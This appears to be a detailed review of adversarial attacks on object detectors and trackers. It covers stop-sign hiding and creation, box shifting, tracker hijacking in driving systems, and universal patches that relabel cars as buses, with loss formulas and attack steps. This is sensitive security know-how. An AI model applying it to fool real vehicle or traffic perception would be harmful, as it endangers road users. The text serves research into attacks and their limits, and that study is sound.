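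Their loss for hiding is simpler:

J = max P(stop sign | s, b),

where the maximum runs over every grid cell s and every box b. YOLOv2 has a 19 by 19 grid with five boxes per cell, so minimizing this one number pushes down the stop-sign probability in all 1,805 boxes. The group tried two forms of the hiding attack, a full-size poster over the sign and a pair of rectangular stickers on it. They filmed each while moving towards the sign from 30 feet (9 metres) away.

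The poster hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, and the stickers hid it in 85.0% and 63.5%. The stickers worked particularly badly when the sign was partly out of view. The poster did not, probably because some of its pattern was always in the picture.

To test the creation attack, the group put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The paper doesn't say how many copies YOLOv2 had to report for a frame to count, so the rate for a single sticker could be lower. The creation attack was more sensitive to the sticker's size, the surroundings and camera movement.

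Creation therefore worked less reliably than hiding in this paper, and at shorter range. But the comparison is not fair, because the group spent much less time on creation and simulated fewer viewing conditions for it. They called the creation results preliminary. They never tested relabeling. They listed an attack that would "preserve the bounding box of an object, but alter its label" as future work, and said researchers had shown it only in digital images. They mentioned ShapeShifter elsewhere in the paper as a poster attack, so they apparently did not think it had settled the question.

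They also ran the hiding videos through Faster R-CNN. The poster hid the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, while the stickers hid it in 58.9% indoors and 18.9% outdoors. This copy of Faster R-CNN had a default confidence threshold of 80%, so a stop sign detected with 75% confidence would count as hidden. The paper gives no figures for an ordinary sign at that threshold and does not test whether the creation stickers transfer.

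### Hiding from far away, creating from close up

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, gave creation and hiding more equal treatment. The final version appeared in 2019. For creation, which they call an appearing attack, they printed a poster 60 centimetres square that YOLOv3 should report as a stop sign. They minimized

(1 − C) + β · Σ (p_j − y_j)²,

where C is the objectness at the position in the detector's output that corresponds to the poster, p_j is the probability of class j there, and y_j is its desired value. The first term produces a box, and the second gives the box the right class. Eykholt and colleagues had handled these one after the other, whereas this loss handles both at once. The poster's position changes from one training image to the next, so the attack has to look up the matching part of the output each time.

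A poster that works close up may not work from far away, because the detector sees different details. Zhao and colleagues attacked only the one of YOLOv3's three scales that handles small objects, because it detects objects from the fewest pixels. The whole poster covers a small area of the image from far away, but only its centre covers a similarly small area from close up. They therefore let the optimizer change the entire poster when it appeared small in the training image and only the centre when it appeared large. This produced one pattern nested inside another.

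To hide a stop sign, Zhao and colleagues used a loss that lowers both the objectness and the probability of "stop sign" and pushes the detector's internal features away from those of a clean sign. Adding the internal-feature term raised the average success rate on YOLOv3 from 53% to 60%. Realistic backgrounds helped more. The team searched the web for pictures of stop signs and roads, and pasted the altered sign where a sign would normally stand. This raised the success rate from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN.

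Backgrounds also affect test results. Zhao and colleagues' stickers hid a stop sign on a pole from YOLOv3 in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors. Without the pole, they hid it in 100% and 76.6%. A detector seems to rely partly on the pole and the street to recognize the sign, so an indoor test makes an attack look stronger than it would be on a road. This may also partly explain the gap between ShapeShifter's results in photographs and in drive-by videos, although the two also differ in distance, movement and lighting.

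Distance helped hiding attacks but weakened creation attacks. Zhao and colleagues filmed both from 5 to 25 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Averaged over the angles, hiding worked in 70% of frames between 10 and 15 metres and 89% between 20 and 25 metres. On a cloudy day, creation worked in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres at every angle, and stayed above 80% out to 25 metres when the camera faced the poster directly. On a sunny day, it weakened quickly beyond 15 metres, which they attributed to reflections. Distance blurs a real stop sign, which helps to hide it, but it also blurs the printed pattern that a creation attack relies on.

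Part of the hiding attack's success at long range and wide angles comes from frames where YOLOv3 would have missed the sign without an attack. YOLOv3 found an ordinary sign in nearly every frame up to 20 metres, but in only 72% of frames between 20 and 25 metres at 60 degrees.

In road tests with a phone mounted in a car, the two attacks had similar success rates. The car started 25 metres away and either drove past on a straight road or turned left at a crossroads, at 6 or 30 km/h. Hiding succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames and creation in 63% to 81%. On the straight road, hiding did better at 6 km/h and creation at 30 km/h, while creation did better at the crossroads at both speeds. With only one rate per condition, these differences are too small to show that either attack is generally easier. The comparison may differ for production cars, because many commercial systems keep a detected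 sign in memory until the car has passed it. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), this makes hiding theoretically at least as hard as creation.

Creation attacks had a clearer advantage over hiding attacks when transferred to other detectors. The posters computed on YOLOv3 worked outdoors in 48.2% of frames on Faster R-CNN, 47.4% on R-FCN and 56.2% on Mask R-CNN, another two-stage detector. The hiding stickers computed on YOLOv3 mostly stayed below 20% outdoors and reached only 9% on Mask R-CNN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, so it is hard to hide a real sign from it and easy to make it report a false one. The advantage may be specific to attacks computed on YOLOv3. Hiding stickers computed on Faster R-CNN transferred much better, with outdoor rates between 58% and 78%, but the paper has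 no creation posters computed on Faster R-CNN for comparison.

The paper has no relabeling attack, but one of its hiding attacks comes close to substitution. To make the stickers look less suspicious, Zhao and colleagues gave some of them a recognizable picture, such as a clock or a person, which they produced by raising the detector's score for that class. A clock sticker hides the stop sign from the detector and also resembles a clock to it. ShapeShifter's "sports ball" design seems to do much the same by accident. However, Zhao and colleagues counted only how often the stop sign disappeared, not how often the detector reported a clock.

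### What happened when others repeated the tests

Later researchers repeated these attacks mainly to find out whether they would make a car run a stop sign. *SoK* (2022), short for "systematization of knowledge", is a survey of attacks on driving software. It includes a simulation of ShapeShifter and two hiding attacks, one by Eykholt and colleagues and one by Zhao and colleagues. The simulated car had a detector, a tracker, a planner and controls, and approached the sign at 10 to 30 mph in different light and weather. ShapeShifter fooled the detector in over 90% of frames within 10 metres of the sign. At 10 mph, each of the other two attacks succeeded in 50 consecutive frames.

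Even so, the car crossed the stop line only with ShapeShifter's sign at 10 mph. In the other cases, the tracker had already recorded the stop sign from farther away and kept the record while the detector missed the sign. At 10 mph, the detector missed ShapeShifter's sign for enough frames in a row that the tracker dropped it. The simulation treated ShapeShifter as a way to hide a sign, so it doesn't show what a planner would do if the detector reported a person at the roadside.

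In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed signs to repeat Eykholt and colleagues' outdoor sticker test. The stickers hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, compared with 63.5% in the original. In that test the camera moves straight towards the sign, but a car drives past a sign at the side of the road. When Wang and colleagues filmed along the road instead, YOLOv2 still found the altered sign in 90% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away. The direction of filming probably explains much of the difference.

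They report a 71.2% success rate for this attack on the roadside sign, averaged over nine distance ranges from 4 to 45 metres. Most of that success comes from distances at which YOLOv2 does not find an ordinary stop sign either. Their figures for an ordinary sign, averaged the same way, give a miss rate of about 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also reprinted Zhao and colleagues' signs from image files that Zhao's group had shared. YOLOv3 detected the altered signs in at least 90% of frames at every distance up to 20 metres, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported that the signs disappeared from 60% of frames on average over 5 to 25 metres when the camera faced them. Against Faster R-CNN, the attack's overall success rate was 5.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to using a copy of the model with different weights. If so, the attack barely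 transfers between two copies of the same design.

They then fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator and found no stop-line violations at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The simulator treated each frame independently, so at a 60% attack success rate the software dropped the sign at random in 60% of frames. Real misses tend to come in runs, which are harder for a tracker to bridge, so the simulation may understate the attacks' effect. This limitation matters less for the signs that the detector nearly always found at close range.

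None of these repeats measured how often the detector reported a person or a ball, so ShapeShifter's relabeling rates still come only from the original 15 photographs and two short videos. The closest test from 2025 was of creating a detection where there is no object. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* remade Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack on YOLOv2 with "person" as the target and pasted the patch into digital images that contained no people. It measured average precision, which is higher when the detector reports the patches as persons more reliably. This was 35.4 on YOLOv2, the model used to compute the patch, and 23.4 on YOLOv3. It was 12.9 on YOLOv4, 10.6 on Faster R-CNN, 3.0 on SSD and 1.8 on Mask R-CNN.

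These detectors are also older, and the test involved no printing. No one appears to have tested the ShapeShifter signs or Eykholt and colleagues' stickers on a current detector in 2025 or 2026. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, attacks on the stop-sign class of general-purpose detectors became less popular after these early papers, while attacks on detectors trained specifically on traffic signs became more common.

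## Moving the box and hijacking the tracker, 2018 to 2021

The attacks on stop signs changed or removed a class. A detector also predicts a position by regression, as numbers on a continuous scale. Faster R-CNN starts from an anchor and predicts four corrections, two that move the anchor's centre and two that change its width and height. An attacker can write a loss on these numbers just as on class scores. The loss can push the corrections away from their true values, which makes the box wrong in an uncontrolled way, or pull the box towards a chosen place. Most early attacks on boxes only tried to make them wrong. Choosing a place for the box became important in 2019, when researchers began to attack the tracker as well.

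### Pushing the coordinates

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked only the first stage of Faster R-CNN, because many two-stage detectors share that design. They selected every proposal j that had an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score s_j above 0.4. For these proposals, they minimized the sum of

log s_j + (Δx_j − τ)² + (Δy_j − τ)² + (Δw_j − τ)² + (Δh_j − τ)².

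The first term lowers the score, which tends to hide the object. The other four pull the predicted corrections towards τ. Li and colleagues set τ to 100,000, far beyond any real correction, so it only determines the direction in which the corrections move.

On 3,000 COCO images, the attack lowered the mean average precision of a Faster R-CNN built on VGG-16 from 59.2 to 5.1, while random noise lowered it by less than one point. Adding together perturbations computed on five other networks lowered the mean average precision of R-FCN from 60.1 to 47.0.

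These figures mix missing objects with misplaced ones, and the paper reports no separate tests of the two parts of the loss. The formula suggests that most of the gradient came from the box terms. With τ so large, each squared term multiplies the gradient of its correction by about 200,000, while the logarithm multiplies the gradient of the score by at most 2.5. The algorithm also stops early if no selected proposals remain, but every run lasted the full 210 steps, so the first stage was still proposing something near at least one object in each image. In the published examples, one detector misses a person, and another finds its target but draws a misshapen box. The attacker cannot choose the final position this way, because the second stage adjusts each box again.

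*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) uses a similar loss. It pulls the proposals towards a preset vector that shifts their centres and distorts their shapes, with a stronger pull on those with higher confidence. This loss is also meant to leave the detector with few usable proposals, not to move an object to a particular place.

### "Shifting a car to the wrong lane"

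A more specific attempt came from Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*. They wanted to move a box sideways, and gave the example of a self-driving car that hits the bus ahead because its detector places the bus in the left lane. Their loss is

L = Σ IoU(b_i, b_t) · R_x(b_i),

where b_t is the true box, the b_i are the candidates that could be detected as the object, and R_x is a candidate's horizontal correction. Minimizing L pushes all of these candidates to the same side. The IoU weights concentrate the attack on the candidates closest to the object, which are the most likely to survive NMS. Attacking only the highest-scoring candidate worked poorly because a different one kept taking its place during optimization.

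The attack changes up to ten small rectangles with soft edges. The optimizer chooses their positions, sizes and texture, with penalties for covering a large area and for departing from the original image. These penalties are meant to help the patches evade a classifier trained to recognize patched images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the box-shifting tests on COCO, the classifier was right 69% to 75% of the time on these patches, compared with 81% to 98% on the other patches tested.

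Zhu and colleagues tested two tasks, hiding an object and shifting its box, on 1,454 images of people from COCO and 1,096 frames showing cars from D²-City, a set of driving videos. Hiding succeeded if no box of the right class overlapped the object at all. Shifting succeeded if no box of the right class had an IoU of 0.5 or more with the object. For cars, the group calls the second task "shifting a car to the wrong lane", and the attack succeeded on 59% to 69% of frames. These rates depend on the group's limit on patch area, which was between 8% and 12% of the car's area. With larger patches, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time, so the patch area it needed is more informative than the success rate. The table shows the average patch area as a percentage of the object's area.

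| Detector | Hiding a person | Shifting a person | Hiding a car | Shifting a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 9.4 | 13.9 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.7 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| SSD | 6.4 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 11.7 |

With this loss, shifting a car took 1.7 to 4 times as much patch area as hiding it, even though the shifting test is easier to pass. A hidden object has no correct box overlapping it, so every successful hiding attack would also count as a successful shift, and would need a smaller patch.

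Meeting the criterion also does not establish that the car appears in another lane. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks met it by removing the box, and others by shrinking it or moving one edge. A box that loses the left half of its width has an IoU of 0.5, but its centre moves by only a quarter of the original width, or 0.45 metres for a car 1.8 metres wide. In their published YOLOv3 example, the best remaining box has an IoU of 0.39. A box that kept its size would have the same IoU if it moved sideways by about 0.8 metres. A car in the next lane is about 3.5 metres away, so its box would not overlap the true one.

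All of these tests were digital, with full access to the detector and a separate patch for each image, which took about six minutes to compute. Later digital attacks have become stronger but no more precise. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacks both the boxes and the labels that a detector outputs. One loss pulls the top-left and bottom-right corners of the best boxes towards the corner of the image, and another makes the detector classify the objects as background. A box with both corners in the same place has no area, so the attack aims to stop the detector from finding objects rather than to make it report a believable position. With pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255, it lowered mean average precision on COCO from 51.0 to 0.4 for Faster R-CNN and from 60.8 to 1.7 for Deformable DETR, a newer design.

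### How a tracker adopts a false box

A small displacement of the box may matter more if it misleads the tracker. Hiding attacks often fail because a tracker keeps its record of an object through a few missed frames. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), Jia, Lu and colleagues described an attack they called tracker hijacking, which exploits this persistence.

They target a common kind of tracker, similar to those in Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. It predicts where each object's box will be in the next frame and pairs the predictions with the new detections according to their IoU. To filter out brief false detections, the tracker starts a new record only after the detector finds an object in H frames in a row. It deletes a record after R frames without a matching box, so a brief miss does not end the record. Jia and colleagues took their main values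 of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R from earlier work. At 30 frames per second, these are 6 and 60 frames.

The attack has four steps:

1. In one frame, a patch on the car suppresses its true box.
2. The same patch produces a box of similar shape slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to match it with the car's existing record.
3. The tracker treats the displacement as movement and gives the record a false sideways velocity. If necessary, the attack suppresses the true box for another frame or two while the record drifts.
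4. The attack stops and the true box returns, but it is now too far from the predicted position to match.

The hijacked record can then continue for up to R frames without any supporting detection. Meanwhile, the tracker treats the real car as a new object and does not report it for H frames.

To find the false position, the algorithm moves the box in the chosen direction as long as the tracker still matches the box with the car's record and the box still overlaps the patch. The overlap matters because a detector's output is easier to influence near the patch. The best position is just inside the matching limit, because a larger shift would create a separate object and a smaller one would give the record less velocity.

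Jia and colleagues describe two uses. In a "move-in" attack, a patch on a parked car makes the tracker place that car in the road, so an approaching vehicle may brake because the car seems to be cutting in. In a "move-out" attack, a patch on the car ahead makes the tracker place it off the road, so the vehicle behind may fail to brake.

### What one displaced box does to the velocity

The tracker's IoU threshold limits how far the false box can move, and the formula given earlier for a box that slides sideways gives that limit. A box 100 pixels wide can move 33 pixels if the tracker requires an IoU of 0.5, and 54 pixels if it requires 0.3. For a car 1.8 metres wide, 33 pixels correspond to 0.6 metres. At 30 frames per second, a car that really moved 0.6 metres between two frames would be moving sideways at 18 metres per second.

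The tracker does not accept all of this movement, because it uses a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction. The filter predicts the position from the last position and velocity, finds the difference e between this prediction and the detected box, and corrects both quantities by a fraction of it:

position = predicted position + αe, velocity = previous velocity + βe.

The fractions depend on how much noise the filter assumes in the detections. Jia and colleagues call this setting cov and put its usual range at 0.01 to 10. A higher value makes the filter give more weight to its own predictions. The version published in 2020 gives the full equations. Solving them for a settled filter, with time counted in frames, gives α = 0.75 and β = 0.5 when cov is 1, and about 0.55 and 0.21 when cov is 10.

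Suppose the tracked car had no sideways velocity and one false box appears 33 pixels to the side. With cov at 1, the record moves 25 pixels and gains a velocity of 17 pixels per frame, or 9 metres per second, which is half the undamped figure. The next prediction is 42 pixels from the true box, beyond the 33-pixel limit, so one attacked frame is still enough.

With cov at 10, the velocity is only about 7 pixels per frame, or 3.8 metres per second, and the attack has to suppress the true box for two more frames:

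| Frame | Detector's output | Record's position after the frame | Next prediction | IoU of that prediction with the true box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False box at 33 pixels | 18 pixels | 25 pixels | 0.60 |
| 2 | No box | 25 pixels | 32 pixels | 0.51 |
| 3 | No box | 32 pixels | 40 pixels | 0.43 |
| 4 | True box at 0 pixels | 40 pixels, no match | 47 pixels | 0.36 |

Damping therefore delays this hijack by two frames but doesn't prevent it. If the tracker then keeps the record for two seconds at 3.8 metres per second, the record moves about 8 metres sideways, which is more than two lanes. The example assumes that the patch can produce a box at the matching limit and that the car doesn't move sideways.

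### Frames needed and the comparison with hiding

Jia and colleagues sampled 100 clips at random from Berkeley Deep Drive, a set of driving videos, and picked 20 of those by hand, ten for each kind of attack. They marked a small area on the back of each target car for the patch and used YOLOv3 as the detector. An attack succeeded if, once it stopped, the car's true box no longer matched any existing record.

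The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average, and with three it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames than move-out attacks, because a parked car already has a velocity relative to the approaching vehicle. The more the false velocity differs from this original velocity, the harder it is to match the true box again.

A single frame was enough in 50% of cases with cov at 0.1 and in 30% with cov at 0.01. This order is odd because a lower value makes the filter follow the detections more closely, which should make hijacking easier by the group's account. Based on the worked example, one frame should also be enough at both settings. The paper does not explain the difference.

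For comparison, the group reproduced an earlier patch attack that only hides the car. The attack succeeded at most 25% of the time when it had hidden the car for fewer than R frames, and only because the vehicle sometimes turned while the car was hidden, so the tracker's record no longer lined up with the car when it reappeared. With R at 60, Jia and colleagues conclude that a hiding attack must succeed in more than 98.3% of frames (59 out of 60), which no published attack had approached.

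That threshold is only a rough guide, because misses tend to come in runs and an attack with a lower overall rate may still hide an object for long enough. ShapeShifter's stop sign did so at 10 mph in the simulation described earlier.

R also heavily affects the advantage over hiding. Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems usually use smaller values, and they ran a second comparison with R at 5 and H at 2. A hiding attack then needs five frames in a row, a sixth of a second, while a hijack needs about three. The hijack also does less damage at these settings, because the false record lasts for at most five frames and the real car is missing for only two.

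Even with the longer settings, a move-in attack is more dangerous than a move-out attack. A move-in attack can leave a false car in the road for two seconds, which is long enough to cause hard braking. After a move-out attack ends, the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds. A following vehicle that accelerated at 3 metres per second squared during that time would gain 0.6 metres per second, so a rear-end crash would probably require repeated hijacks or a very short following distance. The experiment had no planner or vehicle controls, so it did not test whether the attacks would cause hard braking or a crash.

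### Specifying a box and producing one

The main weakness is that the study largely specified the boxes and did not show that a patch could produce them. The success rates are based on how many frames the attack needs if the detector outputs the intended boxes. *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), points out that the earlier study "did not evaluate the effectiveness of their adversarial patch generation method". The figure of nearly 100% is therefore good evidence that three frames of well-chosen errors make the tracker lose a car, but it does not measure how often a patch can cause those errors.

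Jia and colleagues proposed computing the patch by minimizing L₁ + μL₂, where μ is a weight. L₁ suppresses the true box by lowering its confidence and class score. L₂ creates the false box by penalizing errors in its centre and size and raising its confidence and class score. As printed, however, both losses apply to the same candidates, those that contain the centre of the false box. For a candidate with confidence C, L₁ includes C² and L₂ includes (1 − C)², so L₁ pushes C towards 0 while L₂ pushes it towards 1. The text describes L₁ as erasing the original box, so the group may have meant it to apply to different candidates. But the true and false boxes overlap heavily, and many candidates would contain both centres.

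Ma and colleagues found a related problem when they summed the losses for a box's position and its score. The optimizer improved the position first, because that loss had the larger gradient, and often hardly improved the score. The chosen candidate could then be in the right place but still be suppressed by a neighbour in NMS. Their method picks a candidate of suitable size in the right part of the image and optimizes only the scores until that candidate survives NMS. It then adjusts the position, returning to the scores whenever NMS removes the candidate.

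They tested this on ten move-out clips, attacking two frames in each. The hijack succeeded 90% of the time with YOLOv3 and 80% with a camera model from Baidu Apollo. This is better evidence that a patch can produce the required boxes, but the results for the two detectors may differ by only one clip. The group also applied the patches digitally and had full access to both models. In *F&F Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) likewise combined missing and false detections to mislead trackers.

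Using a printed patch is also a problem because the attack has to stop at the right moment. If the patch kept producing the same displaced box, the tracker would keep matching it, and the false velocity would fade as the tracker's record of the car settled at the new position. The vehicle would then detect a car displaced by perhaps half a metre, not one moving out of its lane. Jia and colleagues computed a separate patch for each attacked frame and left physical tests to future work. Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker can change the pattern between frames, for instance with a screen on the back of the car or a projector.

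## Patches that give any car or product a chosen label, 2020 to 2026

The tracker attacks need a new patch for each frame, and ShapeShifter's designs were made for a single kind of sign. An attacker who wants a traffic camera to report a car as a bus, or a shop's checkout to register a cheaper snack, would rather print one pattern that works on any car or product. Researchers call a pattern universal if it works on many objects or images without being recomputed. To change labels, a universal pattern has to make the detector output the chosen class for objects of different colours and shapes while leaving their boxes in place.

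### Choosing labels in a digital image

The digital attack by Chow and colleagues shows what an attacker can do by computing a new perturbation for each image instead of a universal one. The attack takes the detector's own output, replaces the labels with wrong ones, and lowers the full training loss (objectness, box and class) against this target. The objectness and box terms start close to their minimum because the target contains the detector's own boxes. They grow if a step weakens or moves a box, so they hold the boxes in place while the class term changes the labels. The attack takes ten steps and changes each pixel by at most 8 out of 255.

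*TOG* chooses the wrong label for an object in two ways. The "most likely" target is the class with the second-highest score for that object, and the "least likely" target is the class with the lowest. In one photograph of a person and a dog, the most likely targets made the detector label the person as a dog and the dog as a cat, while the least likely targets made it label both as aeroplanes.

On Pascal VOC, the attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 67.4 to 2.1 with the most likely targets and to 1.4 with the least likely. The detectors still reported almost as many objects as before, which suggests that the attack changed labels and did not simply remove detections. With the least likely targets, nearly every object received a wrong label, but fewer than 80% received the chosen one. The targeted success rate was higher with the most likely targets, but mean average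 precision fell further with the least likely targets for every detector tested.

For that success rate, Chow and colleagues count an attack as successful if a box of the chosen class overlaps the original box closely enough, even if the detector still reports the true label as well.

The chosen labels also transferred poorly in the one example the group describes in detail. They computed the attack on SSD300 and ran the image through SSD512, which has the same design but a larger input. The most likely labels did not transfer, and the least likely ones caused SSD512 to report additional false objects.

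The group computed universal perturbations only to hide objects or create false ones. A universal hiding perturbation took eight hours to compute for one YOLOv3 model, and the attacker could then add it to any image in about a millisecond. It was weaker than a perturbation made for each image. It left a mean average precision of 14.2 on a larger YOLOv3 model, compared with 0.3 for the per-image version, and 46.2 on SSD512, compared with 9.9.

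### Clothing and car paint

In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang and colleagues had already tried to make a universal pattern for physical objects. They computed patterns for anyone's clothes and masks, with "dog" and "bird" as the target labels, and kept them close to natural images so they would pass as ordinary prints. Because clothes stretch and fold, they distorted the patterns during training as well as varying the camera's view.

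Their target was Faster R-CNN, and they minimized

L = L_rpn + 10 · L_cls + 0.1 · L_reg + L_TV.

L_rpn lowers the scores of the first stage's proposals and distorts their boxes. L_cls lowers the score for "person" and raises the score for the target label. L_reg distorts the final boxes, and L_TV smooths the pattern. The first 100 rounds use only L_rpn and L_TV, to reduce the number of good proposals before the attack tries to relabel the rest.

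Two of the four terms work against strict relabeling, which needs a strong proposal with an accurate box. Both damage boxes, and one also pushes proposals towards the background. The group measures only how often the detector still reports a person, so a person labeled "dog" and a person missed entirely both count as successes.

In computer-generated scenes, patterns on eight parts of the clothing reduced the detection of standing people from 98% to 7% and of walking people from 95% to 4%. Sitting people were harder to attack, with 46% still detected, because their pose covered some of the patterns. When the group attacked only the classifier, detection was 18% for standing people, 6% for walking people and 54% for sitting people. The group concluded that the joint attack is stronger. The results support this for removing the true label, but the joint attack could still be worse at producing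 the chosen one.

They also printed the patterns and filmed volunteers walking towards a camera. The detector reported a person in 865 of 3,693 frames (23%). The published frames show people labeled as dogs, but the paper does not report how often this happened.

The same study tested two full-size cars, a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, with patterns covering the bodywork but not the windows, lights or tires. The detector labeled the car correctly in 29 of 120 photographs, taken from 8 to 12 metres away, and in 120 of 453 video frames. In the published pictures, the detector labels the car a bird. The group had not set a target label for the cars, so it did not choose "bird".

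### A patch that turns cars into buses

Shapira and colleagues chose a target label and counted how often the detector gave it. Their example is a smart traffic system that monitors a junction and gives priority to buses and emergency vehicles. A driver whose car is labeled a bus might get a green light sooner. The patch goes on the hood, which a camera above the road can see from a distance. The attacker needs a few minutes of video from that camera or one with a similar view, and needs to know only that the detector is one of several common models.

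During training, the software pastes the patch onto the cars in each frame, runs the detector and adjusts the patch. Once the patch starts to work, it is hard to tell which candidates belong to a car. Thys and colleagues trained their earlier patch, which hides people, only on candidates that the detector still gave the true class. With that method, a candidate that changed from "car" to "truck" would drop out of the calculation, even though the attacker still wants to change it to "bus".

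Shapira and colleagues therefore run the detector on the clean frame first and record the final box c of each car. In the patched frame, they select every candidate c′, whatever its label, for which

IoU(c, c′) ≥ T.

T is the IoU limit that NMS uses. The attack selects the candidates before NMS, so it can work on every box that could otherwise survive as a car and cause a double detection.

The loss has one part for each label, plus the smoothing term:

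0.2 · mean[ −log(1 − s_car) ] + 0.8 · mean[ −log s_bus ] + 3 · TV.

s_car and s_bus are a candidate's two class scores. The first average covers only the selected candidates that the detector still labels as cars, and the second covers all selected candidates. For the car in the earlier example, with a car score of 0.8 and a bus score of 0.05, the loss raises the bus score almost five times as strongly as it lowers the car score. (On the network's raw outputs, before they become probabilities, the gradients have sizes 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 for the bus and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the car.) This keeps the candidate from falling below the confidence threshold before the detector labels it a bus.

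Once a candidate's bus score passes its car score, the first average no longer includes that candidate, and nothing in the loss lowers its car score any further. As a side effect, the candidate can end up with high scores for both bus and car. In software that allows several labels per candidate, that alone would produce a double detection.

The training software also has to put the patch where a hood would be. The centre of a car's box is often the windshield, and the hood's position within the box changes as the car approaches. For a box centred at (x, y), with both coordinates running from 0 to 1 and y increasing towards the camera, the group places the patch at

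x′ = x + α · (y · max(x, 1 − x))² · (x − 0.5),

y′ = y + β · y² · (y − 0.5).

They set α and β separately for each camera, using 0.2 and 1 for the main camera. In a 1920 by 1080 pixel frame, the patch for a car at (0.9, 0.6) goes 45 pixels to the right of the box's centre and 39 pixels below it. For a distant car at (0.5, 0.3), the patch goes 19 pixels above the centre. The software skips very small cars and cars cut off by the edge of the frame.

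### What the success rates count

The main patch was trained on 1,500 frames from an eight-minute video, with YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, as the detector. The 94.6% success rate and 12.2% double detections mentioned earlier come from the other 500 frames. The frames are about a quarter of a second apart, so the same car could appear in both training and test frames. Tests on two cameras not used in training largely resolve this concern. The patch switched the labels of 89.8% and 93.5% of the cars on those cameras, while patches of random colours switched between 4% and 13%.

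Much of this comes from selecting candidates by IoU. When the group trained a patch only on candidates that the detector labeled as cars, the patch switched the labels of 55.3% of the cars, with 42.6% double detections.

The paper does not explain how its counts of switched cars and double detections overlap. In the main test, the overlap must be between 6.8% and 12.2% of the cars, so the detector reported between 82% and 88% of all the cars only as a bus. In other tests, double detections outnumber switched cars, so some of them cannot count as switched. Both patterns would make sense if a car counts as switched whenever "bus" has the higher score, even if the detector also reports "car".

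Whether a double detection helps the attacker depends on the traffic system. A system that looks for any bus would respond to the bus label. One that counts vehicles might register two vehicles, and one that checks for conflicting labels might discard both detections.

The group also trained a patch for "truck", which changed the label of 88.9% of the cars. Buses and trucks resemble cars more than most classes do. The results of Chow and colleagues suggest that a less similar label would be harder to produce, but Shapira and colleagues did not test one. They mention emergency vehicles as a target but report no results for them.

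### Other detectors

The patch's effect depends heavily on the model it was trained on. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of cars switched to "bus" and the second is the percentage of double detections.

| Detector tested | Random colours | Patch from YOLOv3 | Patch from YOLOv4 | Patch from YOLOv5s | Patch from two YOLO models | Patch from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 3.1 / 40.6 | 90.5 / 14.4 | 23.1 / 60.0 | 9.7 / 31.2 | 29.7 / 35.3 | 77.8 / 25.4 |
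| YOLOv4 | 3.2 / 0 | 42.5 / 27.6 | 88.0 / 12.3 | 10.4 / 43.0 | 88.0 / 23.1 | 87.6 / 30.7 |
| YOLOv5s | 4.2 / 7.1 | 40.3 / 61.3 | 19.7 / 41.1 | 94.6 / 12.2 | 85.6 / 24.4 | 86.3 / 25.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.5 / 14.5 | 40.3 / 58.3 | 17.9 / 45.2 | 47.8 / 46.7 | 49.0 / 56.1 | 56.9 / 45.3 |

The YOLOv5s patch switched the label of only 9.7% of the cars on YOLOv3. It caused double detections for 31.2%, but random colours caused them for 40.6%, so they are not good evidence of partial success. This copy of YOLOv3 apparently tends to report a bus as well as a car when anything colourful covers the hood.

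Training on all three YOLO models raised the rate for YOLOv3 to 77.8%. This is useful to an attacker who can list the likely detectors, but it doesn't show transfer because YOLOv3 was used in training. Faster R-CNN is the fairer test of transfer because no patch was trained on it. Its rate rose from 47.8% when training used YOLOv5s alone to 56.9% when it used all three models, and the double detections stayed near 45%.

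The paper lists YOLOv4 and YOLOv3 as the training models for its two-model patch, but the patch did well on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s and poorly on YOLOv3. It was probably trained on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s. If so, adding a second training model raised the patch's transfer to YOLOv3, which it was not trained on, from 9.7% to 29.7%, still far below the rate on the training models.

### Toy cars and one real car

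For the physical test, Shapira and colleagues printed the patch on paper, put it on the hoods of a red and a white toy car and drove each by remote control towards a camera. Each clip had about 80 frames, or three to four seconds of video. The detector changed the toy cars' label to "bus" in 95.9% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a printed patch of random colours. The attack also produced 7.5% double detections. The group attributes the slight improvement over the digital test to placement, since a real patch always sits exactly on the hood.

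They also moved the patch and changed its shape. It succeeded 83% of the time on the trunk and 94.2% on the door, though the door had 33.3% double detections. By the same arithmetic as before, the detector reported only a bus in 61% to 67% of the door cases. A narrower patch succeeded 72.6% of the time. A patch trained without the hood projection succeeded 68.6% of the time on the hood, so the projection seems to matter outside the simulation.

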